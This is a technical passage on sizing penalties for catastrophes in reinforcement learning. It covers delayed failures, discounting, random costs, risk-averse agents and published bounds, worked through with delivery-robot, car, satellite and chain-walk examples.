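Ending the episode in the wrong place needs a bigger penalty than crossing an unwanted region. The best route to the goal may take up to C_p steps, all through unwanted regions, with a penalty of C_p step costs each, so the penalty for a bad ending is C_p² step costs. This is the Hc bound again, with c as the largest cost of any step. The penalty for the worst kind of ending is C_p³ step costs. With the paper's example step cost of 0.1 and C_p = 50, the penalties are 5 for an unwanted step, 250 for a bad ending and 12,500 for the worst ending. They grow quickly because each level has to outweigh a full route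 at the level below.

The proofs assume that the outcome of every action is certain. Leahy and colleagues note that a smaller multiplier often works in practice, and that a designer who doesn't know the layout can estimate C_p from experience or set it very high.

C_p depends only on the best available routes, so it can be far smaller than the diameter that Nangue Tasse and colleagues use. In a warehouse of 500 squares where the longest necessary route is 60 steps, C_p could be 61, while the diameter could be close to 500.

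### The penalty as a price for giving up

With P = 30, the delivery robot gives up on any trip longer than 30 steps, so P acts as the penalty for giving up. Kolobov and colleagues treat the penalty this way in their planning model, where the agent can stop anywhere by incurring a penalty D. In their example, a traveler has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city but remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular flight with a layover is much cheaper, but the traveler would miss the concert if they missed the connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so a rational traveler takes the regular flight.

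They also considered charging D only in dead ends, the states from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, but this has an odd consequence. Imagine a state with a single action that costs ε(D + 1). The action reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected cost is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

The state is therefore worse than a dead end, even though the agent might still succeed from it. Raising D doesn't help, because the difference is ε whatever D is. Their model avoids the problem by letting the agent stop, which caps the cost of every state at D. This is equivalent to giving every state an extra action that costs D and leads straight to the goal.

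The delivery robot can take an action of this kind only at the ledge. A robot that can fall over or burn out a motor at any moment can take one in any state, so P has to exceed the remaining cost in every state the robot can visit.

The designer wants the catastrophe penalty P to be large enough that no trip is long enough to justify causing a catastrophe. P therefore has to exceed the cost of the longest trip the robot will ever face, and adding a more distant delivery point later can make a safe penalty unsafe.

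Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects that the size of the penalty has no clear relationship to how often the resulting policy fails. In Kolobov and colleagues' example, for instance, a policy that never fails ties at D = 4 with one that fails half the time. Otsubo instead has the designer choose the highest acceptable probability of failure, then looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those within that limit.

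## What if the catastrophe comes some time after the fatal choice?

The delivery robot receives the penalty P on the same step that takes it over the ledge. In many tasks the penalty comes later than the choice that made it unavoidable, so discounting reduces its value at the time of the choice. A penalty above c/(1 − γ) can then be far too small to deter that choice.

### A car that can no longer stop

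Thomas and colleagues illustrate the problem using an agent that drives a car and can accelerate, brake or do neither. If the car is going too fast and is too close to a pedestrian in the road ahead, it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes immediately. The car is then in a *doomed state*, in which the catastrophe has not happened yet but no action can prevent it.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can slow by at most 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, it has to start braking hard by the time the pedestrian is 40 metres away, because waiting one more step makes the collision certain. Waiting is the fatal choice, and the number of steps from that choice to the penalty is the *fatal delay*, k.

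The agent still has some control over k. If it never brakes, the car covers the 40 metres in 2 seconds, so k is 20. If it brakes as hard as it can from the next step on, the collision comes about 3.2 seconds after the fatal choice, so k is 32.

A penalty P that comes k steps after the fatal choice counts as only γ^k P when the agent makes that choice. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 counts as about 82 if it comes 20 steps later and about 72 if it comes 32 steps later. With γ = 0.9, it counts as about 12 and 3.4 at those same delays.

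Discounting shrinks the penalty more when the delay is longer relative to the agent's horizon, with both measured in seconds. At 50 decisions a second, a 2-second delay lasts 100 steps. If the designer raises γ to 0.998 to keep the horizon at 10 seconds, discounting leaves 82% of the penalty, compared with only 37% if γ stays at 0.99.

### When the delay cancels out

The effect of the delay on the required penalty depends on what the agent pays while it is doomed. Suppose the agent makes the fatal choice at step 0, pays d on each step from 0 to k − 1, and pays P at step k. Its total discounted cost is

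d(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) + γ^k P.

The alternative is to stay safe and pay c at every step forever, which costs c/(1 − γ).

If doomed steps cost as much as safe ones, then d = c, and the agent stays safe when

c(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) + γ^k P > c/(1 − γ).

Subtracting the first term from both sides leaves γ^k P > γ^k c/(1 − γ). The factor γ^k cancels, so the condition is P > c/(1 − γ), however long the delay is. Both courses have the same costs for the first k steps. From step k on, the agent either incurs the penalty P or begins an endless run of step costs, and discounting reduces both by the same factor.

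If doomed steps are free, then d = 0, and γ^k P alone has to exceed c/(1 − γ). The condition becomes

P > c/(γ^k(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 10 steps, the required penalty rises from 10 to 28.7.

For any d, the condition can be written as

P > d/(1 − γ) + (c − d)/(γ^k(1 − γ)).

The delay therefore inflates only c − d, the amount the agent saves on each step by being doomed. With c = 1, γ = 0.9 and k = 10, the thresholds are:

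| Cost of a doomed step | P must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1, the same as a safe step | 10 |
| 0.5 | 19.3 |
| 0 | 28.7 |
| −1, a reward | 47.4 |

A flat charge for time continues between the fatal choice and the catastrophe, so it belongs in the top row. Charges for fuel or effort may shrink or stop, because a coasting car burns little fuel and a falling robot can switch off its motors. The bottom row could describe a car rewarded for speed, since the speed that makes the collision unavoidable also earns the reward.

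The same reasoning works for tasks that end. Suppose the delivery robot is 40 steps from its goal, each safe step costs 1, and a fall from the ledge takes 10 steps. Without discounting, the penalty P must exceed 30 if each step of the fall also costs 1, and 40 if the fall is free. With γ = 0.99, the thresholds are 26.0 and 36.6. A longer free fall wouldn't change the undiscounted threshold of 40, because a later penalty counts just as much.

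When doomed steps have no cost, a doomed agent does best to stall for as long as it can, because discounting makes a later penalty smaller. The k in the formula must therefore be the longest delay the agent can arrange, which is 32 steps for the car. If the agent can stall indefinitely, no finite penalty is enough, because a long enough delay shrinks any P to almost nothing.

### The discount factor with the lowest requirement

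When the penalty is immediate, a lower discount factor always reduces the required penalty. That is no longer true when the penalty is delayed and doomed steps are free. Lowering γ still shrinks the step costs that the agent could avoid, but it also shrinks the penalty. With c = 1, the required penalty is:

| γ | No delay | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,048 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
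| 0.9 | 10 | 28.7 | about 376,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 111 | 273 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,105 |

For k = 10, the requirement is U-shaped in γ. To find the lowest point, we need the γ that makes γ^k(1 − γ) as large as possible. Its derivative is

kγ^(k−1) − (k + 1)γ^k,

which is zero at γ = k/(k + 1). The effective horizon there is k + 1 steps, just long enough to span the delay. For k = 10, this gives γ ≈ 0.909 and a required penalty of 28.5. For long delays, the lowest possible requirement is about 2.7(k + 1) step costs.

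The U is steeper where the horizon is too short than where it is too long. An agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon about nine times longer than the best one for a 10-step delay, and needs a penalty about four times the minimum. An agent with γ = 0.5 has a horizon between five and six times shorter than the best one, and needs a penalty 72 times the minimum. If a designer is unsure how long the fatal delay can be, setting the discount factor too high is therefore the less serious mistake.

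The discount factor γ also determines how much weight the agent gives to a distant goal, so a designer choosing γ has to consider more than minimising the penalty.

### A bound that needs only the range of rewards

Thomas and colleagues prove a condition that covers delayed catastrophes in general. They assume that every action has a certain outcome and that all ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. The designer must specify which states are catastrophes but does not need to know which states are doomed. This is useful because identifying the doomed states would require knowing how the environment works.

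They also assume that from any doomed state, every possible sequence of actions reaches a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, H. For the car, H is at most 40, the number of steps it needs to stop.

As in their other results, the agent pays a penalty C at every step after the catastrophe, forever. The lemma states that every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe action in the same state if

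C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps before the agent starts paying C forever. The return is then

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − γ^H C]/(1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can avoid the catastrophe forever, and its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ) because no step earns less than r_min. The penalty is large enough if the first return is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

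r_max(1 − γ^H) − γ^H C < r_min,

and solving for C gives the lemma.

For a one-off penalty P = C/(1 − γ), the condition becomes

P > [(r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max]/(1 − γ).

If every step costs c, then r_max and r_min both equal −c, and the condition reduces to P > c/(1 − γ). If step costs range from 0 to c, then r_max = 0 and r_min = −c, and the condition becomes P > c/(γ^H(1 − γ)). These are the two results derived above, with H as the delay.

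However, the delay in the proof is one step too short. In the assumption, the H steps start at the doomed state, but in the proof they start at the action that leads there, one step earlier. The longest delay after that action can therefore be H + 1 steps. If doomed steps carry no cost, correcting this raises the required penalty by a factor of 1/γ, or about 1% at γ = 0.99. A designer has to guess H anyway (Thomas and colleagues used 10 steps in their experiments), so adding one to the guess is an easy precaution.

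The bound can also be much too high because it relies only on the range of rewards. Suppose ordinary steps give a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 50, γ is 0.99 and H is 10. The lemma then requires C > 51/0.904 − 50 ≈ 6.4, or a one-off penalty above about 640. The lemma allows for a doomed agent earning 50 on every step until the catastrophe, even if the agent can earn the goal reward only by staying safe. Without the goal reward, a penalty of 111 would be enough.

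### A bound that distinguishes safe and doomed states

The threshold theorem of Massiani and colleagues avoids this problem by treating rewards in safe and doomed states separately. The safe states form the *viability kernel*, a term from control theory for the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Every other state is either a failure or doomed.

They too assume a limit, T, on the number of steps from any doomed state to failure. In discrete time, their threshold is

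p* = [R_doomed(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_worst]/γ^T.

The terms are:

- R_doomed is the highest ordinary reward outside the viability kernel.
- R_leave is the highest reward for an action that does not keep the system in the kernel.
- R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that does.
- V_worst is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy.

The first term inside the brackets is the most reward the system could collect between the fatal choice and the catastrophe. The middle term allows for an unsafe action that yields more reward than a safe one. V_worst is the value of the worst safe future, so subtracting it raises the total when that future brings a net loss. Dividing by γ^T offsets the discounting of the delayed penalty.

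We can check the formula with a constant cost c in every state, including the failure state. R_doomed is then −c, R_leave and R_stay cancel, and V_worst is −c/(1 − γ). The brackets contain

−c(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ) = cγ^(T+1)/(1 − γ).

Dividing by γ^T gives p* = γc/(1 − γ), so the delay cancels again. This is lower than c/(1 − γ) by c, the cost of one step, because this formula adds the penalty to the failure state's ordinary cost.

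If the fatal action and everything after it have no cost, R_doomed and R_leave are zero and p* becomes c/(γ^(T+1)(1 − γ)). This is the earlier formula with k = T + 1, because the fatal action takes one step and up to T more pass before the failure.

Massiani and colleagues point out that the smooth equations engineers use to describe motion often violate the assumed limit on the time to failure. In one simple model of walking, a fall can be unavoidable but take infinitely many steps, which doesn't happen to real robots or people. Similarly, a honeybee coming in to land slows down so that, according to the equations, it would never touch the surface, but it does land because its legs reach the surface first. They argue that a model can be accurate enough for control and still predict the time to failure poorly.

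Their theorem, like the lemma, covers only deterministic systems. They expect it to extend to systems with disturbances if there are states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbances. If no such states exist, they expect the penalty to make the resulting policies worse.

### Falling off a shelf

The example of the robot on a shelf, used earlier to find the exact threshold for an immediate catastrophe, also shows the effect of a delay. With the numbers Massiani and colleagues use, driving the length of the shelf takes 5 units of time, for a total cost of 5 without discounting. If the robot drives off the near end instead, it falls for 1 unit of time before it breaks and receives a reward of 1 per unit of time while falling. Discounting multiplies a reward at time t by e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ makes the robot more far-sighted.

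At the ledge, driving to the far end costs τ(1 − e^(−5/τ)). Falling earns τ(1 − e^(−1/τ)) and then costs e^(−1/τ) P. The robot therefore stays on the shelf when

P > τ(2 − e^(−5/τ))e^(1/τ) − τ.

The table compares this threshold with the one for a robot whose episode ends with the penalty as soon as it leaves the shelf:

| τ | Equivalent γ per unit of time | Penalty at the ground | Penalty at the ledge |
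|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 59 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 5.9 | 4.9 |

The threshold for the penalty at the ground is again U-shaped in τ, with its lowest point near τ = 1.5. At τ = 0.2, the fall lasts five times the robot's time scale, so the penalty has lost more than 99% of its weight by the time the robot breaks. At large τ, the threshold levels off at 6 instead of growing without limit. The robot can stop at the far end at no cost, so even without discounting, a fall saves it only the driving cost of 5 and earns it 1 on the way down.

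The last column illustrates the paper's recommendation to penalise the earlier state when one doomed state leads to another. For the most short-sighted robot in the table, penalising it at the ledge instead of at the ground reduces the threshold by a factor of about 300. Part of the reduction comes from ending the episode before the robot can collect its reward for falling.

The earliest the car could be penalised is when it is first going too fast to stop in the distance left. Applying the penalty then requires knowing the braking distance. If the designer doesn't know exactly where the doomed states begin, penalising a warning sign before the catastrophe can still help, provided the sign reliably means the catastrophe is unavoidable. Otherwise the penalty also discourages safe behaviour.

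### A satellite that needs a penalty of 136

Massiani and colleagues also computed thresholds for a simplified satellite. Its state is its height and vertical speed, and once a second the agent chooses a thrust between −1 and 1. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They divided the possible states into a finite grid to keep the computation short. The grid also guarantees a limit on the time to failure, which the original equations do not.

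In one version of the task, the agent's cost at each step is the square of its thrust, plus 1 if its vertical speed is 2 or more in either direction. This cost is at most 2. With the paper's discount factor of 0.6, c/(1 − γ) is 5, but the paper's safety condition holds only once the penalty reaches about 136.

A short delay can produce a number of this size. If the steps between the fatal choice and the catastrophe had no cost, the formula 2/(0.6^k × 0.4) would give 107 for a delay of six steps and 179 for seven. The effective horizon at γ = 0.6 is only two and a half steps, so discounting removes about 95% of the weight of a failure six steps away.

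In another version there are no step costs, and the satellite earns 1 whenever its height is within 1 unit of the target, regardless of its speed. The worst-case bound for step costs is then zero, but the condition requires a penalty of 111. A satellite that passes through the target zone too fast to avoid catastrophe still earns the reward. Rewards in doomed states can therefore make a large penalty necessary even when safe steps have no cost.

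The figures of 136 and 111 are probably higher than the satellite needs. The paper's condition compares every doomed state with every safe one, which is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary to deter each unsafe action.

Suppose the ledge runs beside only the last 10 steps of the delivery robot's 40-step route, a fall takes 10 steps with no cost until the penalty, and γ is 0.9. Falling can save the robot at most 10 step costs, which are worth 6.5 after discounting, so the penalty must exceed 6.5/0.9¹⁰ = 18.7. The stricter condition also applies at the start of the route, where the robot can't fall, so it requires a penalty of about 28.3. Dividing by γ^k magnifies this overestimate of the avoidable cost, so the gap between the two conditions can become very large when the delay is long compared with the horizon.

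### Discounting only after the catastrophe

Another way to handle the delay is to change where discounting applies. In *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) developed *eventual discounting* for agents whose tasks are written as logical conditions, such as "keep returning to the goal and never enter the blue zone". They want to maximize the probability that the agent satisfies the condition, no matter how long it takes.

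Ordinary discounting can work against this aim. In one of their examples, one action always leads to a good state that the agent can revisit every second step. Another leads with probability α to a good state that the agent can revisit every step, and otherwise to permanent failure. If each visit earns 1, the values are 1/(1 − γ²) and α/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, these are about 50 and 60, so the agent accepts a 40% chance of permanent failure in exchange for more frequent visits.

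Eventual discounting multiplies later rewards by γ only for steps the agent spends in good states. The certain action is then worth 100 and the risky one 60, so the agent chooses correctly.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the same idea to catastrophes. The agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step into or within an unsafe state, which it can never leave, and discounting applies only in that state. Every path that ends in a catastrophe therefore has the same total cost, which the paper gives as 1/(1 − γ), and every safe path has a total cost of zero. At γ = 0.99, a collision has a total cost of 100 whether it happens 10 or 10,000 steps after the fatal choice. The factor γ^k disappears, and a policy that minimises the expected cost also minimises the probability of a catastrophe.

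The correspondence is exact because a safe path never visits an unsafe state. In the general setting of Voloshin and colleagues, a run can visit good states several times and still fail the task. Those visits earn rewards, so the value no longer matches the probability of success exactly. Once the value is multiplied by 1 − γ, it differs from that probability by at most log(1/γ) times the average number of such visits on failed runs. With an average of 10 such visits and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 0.1, or ten percentage points.

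Eventual discounting removes the delay factor, but if safe steps also had a cost, we would still need to know the remaining cost. Those steps would no longer be discounted, so an endless task with a step cost of 1 would have an unlimited remaining cost instead of the finite c/(1 − γ), and no finite penalty would be enough. For the delivery robot, the threshold would be 40 if falling itself has no cost, the same as with no discounting.

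Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this difficulty by leaving step costs out of the safety calculation. They train a backup policy only to reduce the probability of a catastrophe, and a separate task policy to maximize rewards with ordinary discounting. When the task policy proposes an action that is too risky, a safety check replaces it with the backup policy's action.

Their convergence proof for the task policy also requires all task rewards to be zero or positive. During training, they assign a value of zero to every action that fails the safety check. No safe action can have a lower value than that if no reward is negative. But if the delivery robot received −1 for each step, an unsafe action would have a higher value than any route to the goal. The designer would first have to change the rewards or the value assigned to rejected actions.

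## What changes when costs and outcomes are random?

So far, the cost of each step and the outcome of each action have usually been known in advance. In practice, a wheel may slip, a load may be heavier than expected, and a route beside a ledge may end in a fall on one trip in a hundred. Random step costs often leave the required penalty unchanged, but the penalty may need to be many times larger when an action only risks causing the catastrophe.

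### Costs that vary from step to step

Suppose the delivery robot's wheels slip on 5% of its steps. A slip costs 20 and all other steps cost 0, so the average step cost is 0.05 × 20 = 1. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, the mean remaining cost is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The largest possible remaining cost is 20/(1 − γ) = 2,000, which the robot would incur if its wheels slipped on every step.

An agent that maximizes expected return compares the penalty P with the mean cost, so any penalty above 100 is enough. The worst-case bound of 2,000 is twenty times what is needed.

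The variance of a single step's cost is σ² = 0.05 × 20² − 1² = 19. A cost that lies t steps ahead has weight γ^t, so it adds γ^(2t)σ² to the variance of the total. If the slips are independent, these terms add up to σ²/(1 − γ²), and the standard deviation of the remaining cost is

σ/√(1 − γ²) ≈ 31.

At P = 101, carrying on ends up costing more than the penalty in slightly under half of all runs. The robot is still better off carrying on, because it can't tell in advance which runs those will be. Once the slips have happened, the robot has already incurred their cost, and the mean remaining cost is again 100.

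### Costs the agent can see coming

Now suppose the floor is dry and the cost comes from the load. On 5% of trips the robot carries something so heavy that every step costs 20, and on all other trips every step is free. The average step cost is still 1 and its variance is still 19. But if the robot can detect its load, it will base its choice on the 2,000 that a heavy trip costs, so P must exceed 2,000 to keep it off the ledge on those trips. On the other trips, any penalty above zero is enough.

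If the policy has no information about the load, all trips look alike and a penalty of 101 is enough. Adding a load sensor would raise the required penalty about twentyfold. Leaving the sensor out doesn't help if the agent remembers its past costs, because the cost of the first step reveals the load. At P = 150, if such a robot had a heavy load, it would discover this after one step and drive off the ledge at the next opportunity.

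Many real costs lie between these two cases. Suppose the robot can see what the next step will cost. After each step, the cost stays the same with probability ρ, and otherwise the environment draws a new one with the usual 5% chance of 20. If the next step costs 20, the expected cost t steps after it is 1 + 19ρ^t. Discounting and adding these up gives a mean remaining cost of

100 + 19/(1 − γρ).

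P must exceed this amount:

| ρ | Average length of an expensive spell | P must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 119 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 138 |
| 0.9 | 11 steps | 274 |
| 0.99 | 105 steps | 1,055 |
| 1 | the whole episode | 2,000 |

The average and variance of the step cost are the same in every row, but the threshold changes with how much the agent can infer about its future costs from its present situation. Even with independent costs, seeing a single slip in advance raises the threshold from 100 to 119. The worst-case bound is exact only in the last row, where the largest step cost can continue forever.

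A designer who looks only at average costs in the training logs would therefore miss the problem. The spread of the episode totals is more useful, because the standard deviation of the discounted total is 31 with independent slips and about 436 with heavy and light loads. If the measured standard deviation is far above σ/√(1 − γ²), the costs persist, and the designer should calculate a separate threshold for the kind of episode with the highest costs.

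### Agents that avoid risk

The mean is the right comparison only for an agent that is indifferent to risk. Designers sometimes want an agent to avoid very high-cost runs even if this raises its mean cost. Such an agent can minimize the mean of e^(αX) instead of the mean of X, where X is the total cost and α is a positive *risk parameter*. A larger α gives high-cost runs more influence. This approach is called *exponential utility*, and *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) traces it to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972.

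To compare such an agent's preferences with a penalty, we convert the average back into a cost:

(1/α) ln E[e^(αX)],

where E stands for the average. The result is the *certainty equivalent*, the sure cost that the agent treats as exactly as bad as the uncertain X. *Continuous-time Markov decision processes with exponential utility* (2016) studies agents that minimize this quantity for the total undiscounted cost.

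For one step with a 5% chance of a slip and α = 0.05, the certainty equivalent is

20 × ln(0.95 + 0.05 × e¹) ≈ 1.65.

Independent steps simply add up, so 100 undiscounted steps have a certainty equivalent of about 165, although their mean cost is 100. The penalty is a sure cost, so it has to exceed 165. At P = 150, this agent drives off the ledge, while a risk-neutral agent would carry on. The threshold rises with α:

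| Risk parameter α | P must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 100 |
| 0.01 | 110 |
| 0.05 | 165 |
| 0.1 | 277 |
| 0.2 | 651 |
| 1 | 1,700 |

As α grows, the threshold approaches 2,000, the cost of slipping on all 100 steps. The worst-case bound is therefore sufficient even for an extremely risk-averse agent.

A common approximation for the certainty equivalent is the mean plus α/2 times the variance. Here it gives 100 + 0.025 × 1,900 = 147.5, so P = 150 would wrongly pass. The approximation leaves out the skew of the costs, which are usually zero and occasionally large.

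*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) also connects a long-run version of the formula to the worst average cost an agent could face if the true probabilities differed somewhat from those in its model. In the slipping example, the agent with α = 0.05 weighs the outcomes of a step as though the chance of a slip were about 12.5% instead of 5%.

Two earlier results fail for these agents. The first is that only the ratio P/c matters. With exponential utility, scaling the rewards also changes how much risk the agent will accept. If we multiply every cost and the penalty by ten and keep α at 0.05, the threshold for the 100 steps rises from 165 to about 14,000. A penalty of 200, which was enough before, becomes 2,000, which is far too small. The designer must also divide α by ten to keep the old behavior.

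The agent's choice can also depend on how long it has been running. Discounting makes later gambles smaller, and an agent with exponential utility is less averse to small gambles than to large ones. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), a survey of the field, describes an agent that chooses every second period between the same two gambles, one with a higher average but more risk. With a discount factor of one half, the agent takes the safer gamble the first time and the riskier one from then on.

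The same thing happens at the ledge in the endless task with slips. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, the threshold is about 129 at the start and about 109 after 100 steps. At P = 115, a robot that starts beside the ledge drives off the ledge, but one that reaches it 100 steps later continues the task.

### A margin for errors in the estimates

A learning agent has to estimate the mean remaining cost from experience. If the remaining cost has a standard deviation of 31 from run to run, the average over ten independent runs is typically off by about 10. If the true mean is 100 and the penalty P is 101, the estimate will exceed the penalty almost half the time. At P = 120, that happens about one time in fifty.

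Suppose the robot keeps a separate estimate for each of 1,000 positions beside the ledge, each from ten independent runs. Since each estimate has a one-in-fifty chance of being higher than 120, around 20 of them will be. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically a little over three times the usual size, so P would have to be above 130 for falling to look worse at every position.

More experience reduces the margin only slowly, because the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Reducing the margin from 10 to 1 takes about 1,000 runs instead of ten. Overestimates of the cost also tend to last longer than underestimates, because the robot can correct its estimate only by carrying on. Raising the penalty P leaves more room for error, but it also adds sampling noise if the robot sometimes falls.

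### Actions that only risk catastrophe

In all of these cases the agent either causes the catastrophe or avoids it. More often, it chooses between a safe course and a cheaper one that might go wrong. Suppose the safe course has a total cost of S. The risky course costs R if it succeeds, but with probability ε it ends in the catastrophe and costs P instead. The agent takes the safe course when

(1 − ε)R + εP > S,

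which we can rearrange as

P > R + (S − R)/ε.

If the robot can take a 100-step route through the middle of the warehouse or a 90-step route along the ledge, S = 100 and R = 90 without discounting. With a 1% chance of falling on the ledge route, P must exceed 90 + 10/0.01 = 1,090. A penalty just above 100 stops the robot from driving off on purpose, but the robot would still take the ledge route to save ten steps.

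| Chance of falling ε | P must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 100 |
| 0.1 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 1,090 |
| 0.001 | 10,090 |
| 0.000001 | about 10 million |

The formula also reproduces the tie at a penalty of 4 in the example from Kolobov and colleagues. With S = 3, R = 1 and ε = ½, it gives a total cost of 5 for a failure, which consists of 1 for the action and 4 for the penalty.

A small risk on each step creates the same problem in an endless task. Suppose the robot normally incurs a cost of 1 per step, but it can drive faster at a cost of 0.9, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal crash on each fast step. With γ = 0.99, the worst-case bound is 100, but P has to exceed 99.9 + 0.1/0.0001, or about 1,100, to make a single fast step unattractive.

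At P = 101, the robot would therefore always drive fast, with an average discounted cost of about 90 instead of 100. Over 10,000 steps, its chance of crashing is about 63%. The worst-case bound c/(1 − γ) prevents the agent from choosing a certain catastrophe, but not from accepting a small risk of one at every step.

The safe course may have some risk too. If it fails with probability δ and the other course with probability δ + ε, the condition becomes

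P > R + (1 − δ)(S − R)/ε.

The required penalty grows with 1/ε, where ε is now the difference between the two risks. Getting an agent to choose a 30% risk of failure over a 31% risk can take as large a penalty as getting it to choose perfect safety over a 1% risk.

### Why no penalty covers every risk

However large the penalty P is, the agent will accept a risk ε if ε is small enough. One penalty is therefore guaranteed to work only if there is a smallest non-zero difference in risk between the available policies. Such a difference exists if a task has finitely many states and actions, because there are then only finitely many policies with one fixed action per state. But it may be extremely small, and the designer rarely knows it.

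When the agent can adjust its risk continuously, there may be no smallest difference at all. Suppose the robot can choose how far to stay from the ledge. Each metre of clearance adds 1 to its cost, and at a clearance of d metres the chance of falling is e^(−d). If we ignore the other costs of the trip, it minimizes

d + Pe^(−d).

For a penalty P, the best clearance is d = ln P, which leaves a 1/P chance of falling. A penalty of 1,000 leaves a risk of 0.1%, and 10,000 leaves 0.01%. No finite penalty produces the safest possible policy, because more clearance would always reduce the risk further.

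The penalty then determines how much risk the agent will accept to reduce its other costs. At P = 1,090, the robot in the earlier example will accept up to a 1% chance of falling to save ten steps. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* points out that tuning a failure penalty gives an operator only implicit control over the trade-off between safety and efficiency. We could calculate the resulting risk in the clearance example only because we had a formula for how it decreases with distance.

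Risk aversion makes gambling on the catastrophe much less attractive. With exponential utility and α = 0.05, the robot choosing between 100 safe steps and 90 steps along the ledge takes the safe route when

0.99e^(0.05 × 90) + 0.01e^(0.05P) > e^(0.05 × 100).

This holds for any P above about 174, compared with 1,090 for a risk-neutral agent. If the chance of falling, ε, is one in a million, the threshold is about 358 instead of roughly 10 million, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. So risk aversion raises the required penalty when the step costs are uncertain and lowers it when the catastrophe is uncertain. The threshold still grows without limit as ε shrinks.

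An infinite penalty doesn't solve the problem either when some risk is unavoidable. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of planning a climb of Mount Everest. Every plan carries some chance of a fatal accident, so an infinite penalty makes every plan's expected cost infinite, and the agent can't tell a careful plan from a reckless one. They suggest finding the plans most likely to succeed and choosing the one with the lowest cost among them.

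Teichteil-Königsbuch's *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* develops a similar rule, which counts costs only on the runs that reach the goal. This rule needs no penalty, but the agent will accept any extra cost to reduce risk even slightly. Otsubo proposed his limit on the probability of failure because such policies can be too conservative.

### The minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried to derive a single penalty, the *minmax penalty*, that accounts for both task length and randomness. It uses the diameter D, the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, and the *controllability* C, which measures how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends up safe.

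For any two policies, the probabilities of ending safely can be compared from each state, and the largest difference recorded. C is the smallest of these recorded differences across all pairs of policies. Without randomness, a policy either ends safely or doesn't, so C is 1. C approaches zero when some choice barely changes the risk.

Taken literally, C would also be zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, such as two safe routes around the same shelf. In the paper's example, equally safe policies count as one, so C must mean the smallest nonzero difference.

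In terms of P, the first version of the paper requires

P > (r_max − r_min) × D/C,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. If the smallest reward is itself a larger penalty than this, P has to exceed that instead. The reasoning resembles the formula for risky actions. An unsafe policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × D in ordinary rewards compared with a safer one. It also raises the probability of the catastrophe by at least C in some state. If C × P is greater than the most it could gain, the unsafe policy can't be the best one.

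The formula works only if the range of rewards includes the zero reward that follows the end of an episode. The delivery robot gets a reward of −1 on every step, including the one that reaches the goal, so without that zero, r_max − r_min is 0. The formula then falls back on the smallest reward and gives P = 1, but the robot needs a penalty above 40. The paper's example avoids this mistake by giving a reward of 0 after an episode ends, and its algorithm does so by starting its estimate of r_max at 0.

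With zero included, the bound is safe but can be much too high. For the robot that chooses between 100 safe steps and 90 steps with a 1% risk, D is 100 and C is 0.01, so D/C is 10,000, while the exact threshold is 1,090. The bound is higher because it also covers risky routes that save almost the entire cost of the trip, and this one saves only a tenth. If the risky route took a single step, the exact threshold would be 1 + 99/0.01 = 9,901, close to the bound.

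### Testing the bound on a chain of four states

The first version claimed that its bound is exact, and the earlier counterexample to that claim involved no randomness. The paper's four-state example, *chain-walk*, needs a penalty above 2 in its deterministic version, and it is small enough to test the claim by hand when outcomes are random.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a number p to set how much chance there is in the chain. The agent starts in state s₀ and has two actions:

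- a₁ leads to s₂ with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state s₁ with probability p;
- a₂ leads to s₂ with probability p and to s₁ with probability 1 − p.

From s₂, both actions reach the goal s₃ with probability 1 − p and otherwise leave the agent in s₂. Each ordinary step costs 1, and entering s₁ costs P.

From s₂ the agent needs 1/(1 − p) steps on average to reach the goal. Going from s₀ to s₂ and on to the goal therefore costs

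1 + 1/(1 − p) = (2 − p)/(1 − p).

The only other outcome is to enter s₁ and pay P. Both actions in s₀ lead to these same two outcomes and differ only in how likely each one is. The agent will choose the safer action exactly when the unsafe outcome costs more, so the threshold is

P > (2 − p)/(1 − p).

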